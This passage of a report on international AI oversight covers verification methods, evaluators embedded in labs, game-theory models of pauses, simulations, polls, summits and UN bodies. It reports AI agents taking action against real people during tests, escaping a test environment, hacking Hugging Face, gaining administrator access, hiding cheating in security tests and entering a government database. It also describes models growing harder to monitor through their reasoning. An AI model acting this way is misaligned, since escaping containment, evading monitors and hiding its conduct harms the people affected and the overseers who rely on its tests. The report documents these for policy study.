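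Estimates of when the technical methods will be ready are rough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that checking many agreements is probably feasible even at short notice, given enough political will and some cooperation from the countries involved, but that the vast majority of the methods first need years of research. The Oxford Martin School estimated that methods for data centres would take a few years of serious effort. An agreement signed now would therefore need cruder measures, such as moving chips to a few sites where inspectors could watch them.

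Many measures have been proposed, but little equipment has been built and then withstood attempts by hostile experts to defeat it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred.

If verification takes several years to develop, governments that wait for a crisis to begin the research could see a pause break down before the equipment is ready. In Gan's model, two rivals can sustain a pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner and leaves the other side less time to respond. In one worked example, the pause is sustainable only through month 18.9, though that figure depends on the example's assumptions and is not a forecast.

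### What tests can establish

By checking the chips, an agency would learn which model a developer had trained, but not whether the model was dangerous. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements, but there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Researchers are learning to interpret models' internal workings, but they can't yet do it well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

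Testing a model against a capability threshold is more useful for showing that it is dangerous than for showing that it is safe. A model that breaks into a well-defended network during a test clearly has that ability, but a model that fails may have done so only because of the testing conditions.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has found that even measuring ability is becoming harder. It gives models tasks that people have also done, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task a model completes half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. If that trend held for another year, testers would need tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly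 seven working weeks. Paying skilled people to do enough of these would be slow and expensive, and new models might appear before they had finished.

Tests of many important abilities also have no answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest real limits in the models, but they depend on human graders, so a government whose company faced a ban could dispute them much more easily than a failed calculation.

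Testers also want to know whether a model will misuse its abilities. They often read its *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem, and a second AI system can monitor this text for signs of trouble. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how such oversight might become harder. AISI then tracked the problem in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected.

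OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also found that models are becoming harder to monitor, and it identified some of the causes. Better initial training and some design changes help models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and later training can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI's researchers called their two measures imperfect but expected models to become harder to monitor as they became more intelligent. If they are right, an inspector who finds nothing suspicious in a model's written reasoning would learn less from that result than from the same result a year earlier.

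Testing can cause harm. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October, it could resume most of its work, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An international agency would need similarly secure facilities, and an accident abroad could also become a diplomatic incident.

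AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge while companies are still developing a model. Evaluators need to be inside the company to detect those risks.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team the kind of access its own employees have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, notes that they can publish their conclusions without the company's approval, but Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information. The company also works with SecureBio and Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

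OpenAI followed in mid-November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

METR's 5 November report shows what an inspector can learn with a company's consent. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This suggests that progress can speed up inside a company well before outsiders see the results.

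METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. As a result, readers could not check most of the reasoning. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently, but few will be able to see it.

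METR has already used its access to correct the public record. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain, and METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider could make this comparison only by seeing both versions.

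*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The criticism about authority is the most serious for an international agency. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, the public would probably notice and draw its own conclusions, but METR could not make Anthropic let its staff back in.

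Redactions would cause another problem for an agency that worked the same way. Readers in California may accept METR's word about evidence they can't see, but the Chinese government would have much less reason to accept an American evaluator's word that an American company had slowed down. The US government would be just as doubtful about a Chinese evaluator. An agency would probably need staff from both countries to see the unredacted evidence, which companies and governments would be least willing to share.

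These arrangements provide almost no evidence about a state that wants to keep inspectors out. METR's staff went where Anthropic invited them, and a visit to one company's offices cannot show that a government has no secret data centre elsewhere. Such a state could refuse entry, move the work or threaten employees who talked. Other governments would then depend on satellites, informants and spies. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA, too, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

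Baker and colleagues also suggest presuming that a state that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as nuclear inspectors may do. This would discourage states from refusing inspections, but only if they had already agreed to allow them.

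## Evidence from history, models and polls on whether states would join

Inspectors can use their equipment only where a government lets them in, so the proposals make political assumptions as well as technical ones. They assume that rival powers see a shared danger, that a shock would push them into an agreement, that excluding holdouts would lead them to join, and that there is enough time for all this to happen.

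### How long earlier agencies took

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, and the IAEA's Statute took effect in July 1957, 43 months later. The convention that created ICAO took effect more quickly, in April 1947, 28 months after governments signed it in December 1944.

If the length of task that AI models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, METR's November 2026 rate, it would double about 12 times in 43 months and nearly eight times in 28 months. Twelve doublings would lengthen those tasks about 4,000-fold, from 27 hours to more than fifty years of full-time work. Nobody could test a model on such a task, so this illustrates the pace and is not a forecast. METR's January estimate, which put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, would give almost 15 doublings in 43 months (METR, 2026).

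On either estimate, an agency that took as long to set up as the IAEA would start work with rules written for much weaker systems. But two agencies are a small sample, and both are successes, unlike the Baruch Plan of 1946, which never produced an agency. ICAO's history also suggests that a provisional organisation could save time, since one began work in June 1945, six months after the convention was signed.

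Founding an agency doesn't guarantee that its powers are adequate. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was checking the sites it had declared. The discovery led to stronger inspections, which supports the idea that a shock can produce agreement. But the IAEA's board took about six years to approve the Additional Protocol, even though the agency already had a treaty, a staff and a budget.

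### When a state obstructs inspectors

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes three cases where inspectors, or the states behind them, faced a violation.

Whistleblowers exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken the NPT. Sanctions led to negotiations, and under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Wasil noted in November 2024 that other countries were still trying to save the deal, but in June 2025 Israel and the United States carried out air strikes on Iran.

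Sanctions therefore led a medium-sized country to negotiate and to let inspectors into its facilities, which is some of the best evidence that exclusion can work. But the arrangement lasted only as long as the great powers supported it, and the United States was the first to leave.

The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, has stronger inspection rights than the IAEA. It can launch a challenge inspection in any member state at 12 hours' notice. These rights did not help much with Syria. After finding in 2021 that Syria had violated the chemical weapons treaty, the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges, but Russia used its position on the Security Council to protect Syria from stricter measures.

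Russia was even harder to deal with. In 2024, the US government determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council and faced American sanctions, but Wasil reports that the OPCW opened no official investigation. The three cases suggest that an agency can establish facts about a weak state but needs the great powers' help to act on them, and that it can do very little about a great power such as the United States or China.

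Wasil still thinks inspectors are worth having, because trusted findings help governments negotiate. He also argues that an AI agreement needs to last only until researchers learn how to control advanced systems. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, was much harsher in June 2023, arguing that if AI is as dangerous as the alarmists believe, and they try to fix it with an IAEA-style solution, "we're already doomed".

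That conclusion depends on how many failures the world can survive. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so the nuclear regime has failed several times without a nuclear war. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could be fatal, an agency with the same record would not be good enough. It could still do a lot of good against lesser dangers, such as models that help criminals attack computer networks. The nuclear failures also fit Belfield's defence of the IAEA, since most came after violations had been detected.

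### When rivals would gain from a pause

A formal model can show which conditions an agreement needs, given certain assumptions about what governments want. In Gan's model, the players are a leading country and a follower six months behind. They have agreed to pause, and each decides whether to comply or to advance in secret. In the main example, they receive these illustrative payoffs before paying for monitoring:

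| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race. But without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so they race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. With monitoring, a country that catches the other cheating in time can resume its own development, which leaves the cheat with 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32 per cent chance of being caught is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as from complying.

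The discovery must come before the cheat has gained a decisive lead. Gan calls this period the response window. The shorter it is, the more monitoring the countries need. Cooperation is possible only if, for both countries,

ln((T − R) / (C − R)) / w ≤ (C − R) / η

where C, T and R are the payoffs from a joint pause, an undetected breakout and a race, w is the response window in months, and η is the cost of each unit of monitoring. The left side is the monitoring needed to deter cheating, and the right side is the most a country would pay for.

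At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, and enough monitoring to deter it would take up 0.86 of each country's gain of 1.5. As computing power grows, the catch-up time falls to 5.7 months by month 24, when monitoring would take up 1.80, more than the pause is worth. The limit of 18.9 months is the point at which monitoring takes up the pause's full value. If monitoring took up half as much, the limit would be 31.8 months, but if it took up twice as much, no agreement would be possible from the start. A verified commitment to match each other's safety research would extend the limit to 25.5 months by making the pause more valuable.

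One of the variations shows that more danger does not always make agreement easier. When Gan used the risks of the scenario behind the model, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing. Its threat to resume development was not believable until 6.1 months of safety research had made a race less deadly, so cooperation was possible only from then until month 10.4. Even when cooperation is possible, racing remains a stable outcome if each country expects the other to race.

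*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful that fear could restrain states. In its model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of building superintelligence first, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, which harms both. A safe win is worth 1, and in the harshest version the loser gets nothing.

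If the two states are equally capable and fairly sure what superintelligence requires, the paper's formulas imply that a joint pause is stable once each government thinks losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A government would pause while its rival raced only if it thought losing control was about 8.9 times as bad or worse. Between these two values, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the governments trust each other. An agency could help most in this range, by giving each government reason to believe that the other has stopped.

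The two models differ on whether a large lead makes agreement easier. In Gan's model, near equals have less time to respond to a secret advance, so they need more monitoring. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement at the example's monitoring cost. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state far behind is the hardest to satisfy. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both pause, the laggard will join the pause only if it thinks losing control is about 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. American export controls would therefore give the United States more time to respond in Gan's model, but give China more reason to race in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Both effects could be real, and neither model is detailed enough to show which is larger.

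No model can show whether governments are that afraid. Roussel and colleagues argue that the fear is growing, and cite open letters, American polls and the AI safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. Most of this evidence is about what researchers and voters think, and little of it concerns the Chinese government. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

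Not all American strategists see the danger as shared, and a government that fears AGI can still conclude that it must not let a rival build it first. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare to "reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first".

### Simulated races and crises

Role-playing exercises put people in the position the models describe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024. In a typical game, one team plays the American government, another the Chinese government, and two more technology companies. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

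Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between making AI more capable and making it safer. It can keep these choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice.

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could privately ask each team whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity was not. Talks that began only in the last turns usually failed, and the side that was behind often attacked to stop the other from finishing. Facilitators almost always offered teams the choice to delay their most advanced system over safety concerns, but no team took it. The best results came when players saw the problem early, spent years building trust and agreed on rigorous verification.

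When a team in the games disrupted the supply of chips, for instance through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, AI progress slowed but did not stop, and relations between the teams became less stable. An agency that relied on withholding chips from excluded states might therefore gain time but make its members' main rival more hostile.

These results are suggestive, but the game's design shaped them. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the outcomes and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules also made defection easier if the teams had put less effort into verification, so any link between weak verification and defection was partly built into the game. At least 21 of the games were played in Britain and none of the in-person ones were played in China, so the Chinese teams' choices probably reflect how outsiders imagine Chinese leaders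 would behave. Those teams generally took safety at least as seriously as the American ones did.

Two sets of exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, tested how officials might react to a shock, though neither included a Chinese team. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs in which participants played senior US officials advising the president. They first faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

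The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A real incident could therefore bring rivals together or set them against each other, and governments might have to respond before they knew the cause. An agency that could investigate quickly and that both sides trusted would be valuable, but it would have to be set up before the incident.

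*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the other exercise, six sessions in which US officials learned that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had crossed a threshold for AGI and asked for government support. The news strengthened two positions. Participants who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

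Real incidents have so far had a similarly limited effect. They helped prompt the Call for Control, but neither the United States nor China signed it at launch.

### What voters say they want

American voters seem to like the idea of an international AI agency. For the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), University of Maryland researchers questioned 3,610 registered US voters between 16 and 23 February 2024. After reading a briefing and arguments on both sides, respondents favoured having the United States work for an international "agency to regulate large-scale AI projects".

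The same survey found 81 per cent support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Support had fallen to 74 per cent by the summer of 2025, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers 1,202 US adults. Republicans and Democrats supported the treaty almost equally. Most respondents found the arguments against it convincing, including that it could give enemies the upper hand, but found the arguments for it more convincing. The question was about weapons, so the answers are only indirect evidence on frontier AI.

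Other American polls asked about domestic policy:

- In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) gave 1,007 likely voters a choice between two approaches to the most advanced AI. Mandatory safety and security standards beat a ban on more powerful AI by 66 per cent to 21.
- The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.
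- A Fox News poll of registered voters offered a choice between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten chose the careful approach, but that voters did not agree on who should regulate AI.

The polls show more support for an agency that sets standards than for a treaty that halts development. In the Fox poll, most voters preferred caution even when the question mentioned competition with China. These figures give little backing to politicians who say the public would punish them for slowing down.

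But people can approve of an agency in a poll without having to accept the consequences of joining one. Voters might feel differently about Chinese inspectors in American data centres, or about an agreement that their own party opposed. All these polls are American, so they don't measure opinion in China, where the public has much less influence over the government anyway.

Expert opinion does little to fill this gap. The 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite is evidence that many AI researchers see a danger, but those researchers could still think an international agency would be useless or arrive too late.

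## What governments did, 2023 to 2026

Governments held four summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026. They founded no agency at any of them, and they promised less about dangerous systems at the last two than at the first two.

### Four summits

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Most specific promise on dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Support a research network on frontier safety |
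| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Propose thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | Refused | Signed | Make AI "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | Signed | Signed | Recognise voluntary measures led by industry |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments acknowledged that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both signed it. The signatories agreed on much less about what to do. They would work "through existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", support research and meet again. They did not offer even to study an international inspectorate, which OpenAI's founders had called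 for less than six months earlier.

In Seoul, ministers went further by planning to identify thresholds at which a frontier model would pose a severe risk without safeguards, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They said a model could create such a risk by giving non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

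This was the start of a capability threshold, two years before heads of government asked for one in the Call for Control. But no international body would have applied it. Each government would make rules for frontier AI in its own jurisdiction and promote outside evaluation of models developed there.

HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists the Paris summit's priorities as trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. It mentions no thresholds for severe risk. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces a note limiting the Paris statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The summits therefore excluded military AI, as the 2023 IAIO proposal did.

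At the 2026 New Delhi summit, the signatories wrote only this about security: "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". An AFP report published by TRT World, *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026), found no concrete commitments in the text. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counts 88 signatory countries instead of 86, probably by including the two organisations that signed. The declaration's seven themes include access to AI resources, economic growth and training. According to NewsX (2026), India's technology minister called the summit a "grand success" and pointed to more than $250 billion in promised infrastructure investment.

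The number of signatories roughly tripled as the promises about danger got weaker. That fits the trade-off between strict rules and wide membership that Cihon and colleagues described in 2020. But the hosts also chose the subjects: Britain called its meeting a safety summit, while France chose "action" and India "impact". Whatever the participating governments believe, a summit about investment will produce few promises about loss of control.

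### Two refusals and three new names

Business Standard (2025) reports that the United States and Britain refused to sign the statement at the Paris summit. They had different reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain's complaint was partly that the text was too weak, so its refusal is poor evidence that it had lost interest in oversight.

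The British and American AI safety institutes, and the network that connects such institutes, have all dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain launched what it called the world's first AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, according to a government statement published by the UK Parliament. It renamed the body the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

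Testing continued under the institutes' new names. Britain's institute still studies whether people could lose control of AI. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and in May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The new names are better evidence of how governments wanted to present the work than of how much they did. The institutes test models under voluntary agreements and can't stop a release, which is a bigger obstacle than the renaming to Belfield's plan to grow an international agency out of them.

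### The American turn against global governance

The American position at the UN changed much more sharply. In December 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due to chair a Security Council meeting on AI that the United Nations described as a signature event of the American presidency of the Council. There, Britain's representative thanked the United States for its leadership in AI governance, including the General Assembly's first resolution on AI (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*).

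The Council discussed AI again on 24 September 2025, with South Korea presiding, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that the American delegation criticised the UN's role and opposed centralised governance of AI. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praises the speech and summarises it as a refusal to let the UN dictate American policy.

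In June 2026, the US government offered an alternative at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged free-market countries to form partnerships to pursue "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs (Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Tanner and colleagues report that 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Germany and Kazakhstan became partners in Pax Silica that month and signed the Call for Control in September, so at least some governments saw no contradiction between joining an American supply-chain initiative and supporting international oversight.

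### The UN's panel and dialogue

In 2024, the UN's advisory body put off the question of an agency, and member states adopted the parts of its report that gave nobody power over developers. In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel, which Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa co-chair, writes annual reports and shorter briefs on non-military AI. The co-chairs left policy recommendations out of the first report because they thought including them would politicise the evidence.

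The UN dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 member states entitled to take part. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption. China supports the UN process. No leading power stayed out completely, but getting such broad participation meant limiting delegates to discussion.

In the more than 1,500 written submissions received in preparation for the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and access) first. Most other groups put safety first. Putting capacity-building first is reasonable for a country without frontier developers or much computing power, and it helps to explain why a scientific panel and a place to speak were easier to agree on than an inspectorate.

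Even these modest bodies have an uncertain future. The panel's mandate lasts three years, and the dialogue's covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly would have to extend the dialogue's mandate before it could grow into an agency. Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that states must use both bodies to build cooperation, Xinhua reported.

### The summer of 2026

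Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN panel's first brief was about this incident. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a tool not designed for communication between agents. They gained administrator access, and some hid their attempts to cheat in security tests.

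The panel found that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, which better engineering can fix. It also warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they are doing. Supporters of a light approach could stress the cybersecurity finding, while supporters of an agency could stress the warning about training.

Australia had a similar incident. On 23 September, its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics database. *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026), a Reuters report published by Chronicle.lu, dates the incident to June. Australia had signed the Call for Control two days before the disclosure. These incidents showed governments that escaped agents were a real danger, even to countries that don't build them.

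On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

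The Trump administration's restriction of a leading American company was a stronger act of control over a frontier developer than any international body has managed. It is strong evidence that the administration sees some danger in frontier AI and does not reject government intervention on principle. But the administration made the decision alone, and allied governments whose companies used the models had no vote.

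### China's organisation

China proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a plan in 2024 to help countries build AI capacity, and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025, according to Wong and Fedasiuk's *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026).

The most ambitious proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Most of the UN's 193 members, including the United States, did not join.

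The organisation would count as an international AI agency in the broad sense, but it is closer to the 2018 IAIO proposal than to any modelled on the IAEA. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation and have not presented it as a body that would inspect developers or restrict frontier training. Its headquarters would also be in China, whose developers are among those that most need oversight.

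Wong and Fedasiuk argue that China gains influence in developing countries from such proposals even if the cooperation is mostly symbolic. They point out that Chinese authorities have so far treated model safety mainly as a matter of regime security. A government-linked institute's safety benchmark, for instance, includes a category for politically sensitive content. A country could therefore agree with China that AI must be "safe" and mean something different by it. Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to take part in multilateral bodies so that China doesn't write the standards by itself.

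### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France, which held the UN Security Council's presidency, called a ministerial meeting on frontier AI during the UN's high-level week. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the first Council meeting to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The United States and China, the two countries most important to an agency, both took part.

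The speakers from outside government asked for more than the major powers were offering. Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and secure channels for sharing information about new threats (Xinhua, 2026, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*). Amodei suggested starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments.

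Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was more worried about unequal access to powerful AI. He said that his company had used an open Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because American tools had refused more of its requests. His example complicates the case for restricting open models. He also wanted companies to share full records of what their agents had done.

Kratsios warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected outright any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Trump also said that his country would encourage AI and watch it closely.

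China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite position. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he warned major powers against using their dominance in AI to pursue "digital hegemony", called AI an asset that all humanity should share, and said technology companies should submit to public oversight. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) describes the White House as so isolated on the issue that its position contrasts even with Xi's.

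The contrast is weak evidence about whether China would admit inspectors. "Public oversight" could mean oversight by the Chinese government, which already regulates AI companies. China can also veto any enforcement by the Security Council. It gives up nothing by supporting a UN framework while the United States blocks one. In these remarks, Fu did not offer other countries access to Chinese laboratories.

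The meeting was a briefing and created no new powers. The day after, Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, said that calls for coordination were welcome but not enough. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he calls for every country to license frontier developers and exclude from its market those that fail basic safety requirements. Countries could do this without American consent, though a small country would mostly be depriving itself of the developers' products.

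### The American and Chinese channel

The United States accepted one kind of international cooperation that September. After a summit with China, it announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The Center on International Cooperation calls it a narrow deal. The deal leaves out every other country, including those where the next incident might happen.

A channel of this kind could still be very useful. If an escaped agent attacked Chinese networks, American officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. In the RAND exercise about rogue AI agents, participants' preferred responses depended heavily on whom they suspected. But each government decides what to send through the channel, and the announced arrangement does not include inspectors or an agreed limit on development, so neither country can use it to check whether the other's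 companies have slowed down.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That agreement goes beyond the civilian AI covered by the summits, but Voice of America reported that neither government put it in a written statement after the talks, which makes it hard to hold them to it.

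### The Paris declaration of 9 November

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as launch signatories of Macron's Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Ten companies, several of them American, and four civil society groups signed the same text. The United States, China, Britain, Google, Meta and xAI were not on that first list.

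The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format through a shared public repository. This would partly revive the work ministers had planned in Seoul and make it easier to compare tests from different countries, which any later agency would need to do.

The declaration's signatories committed themselves to strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities", with independent evaluation. National authorities would supervise compliance, so the most important decisions about an American company would remain with the United States government, which did not sign. The declaration creates no international body that could overrule a national regulator.

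### Explaining the decline

Between 2023 and early 2026, governments stopped trying to define severe risk together at summits, and the United States went from organising UN discussions of AI to warning others where such discussions must not lead. An international inspectorate was not among the ideas dropped, because none of the summit texts had ever included one.

The best explanation for the lack of an international inspectorate is that the 2023 calls for one never had enough state backing. Companies and researchers made the most detailed demands. Guterres supported the idea but said that only states could carry it out. Governments chose existing forums at Bletchley, when public attention was at its height. By September 2024, the UN's advisory body had also declined to recommend an agency. These decisions all preceded the American election that November, so the new administration cannot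 have caused them.

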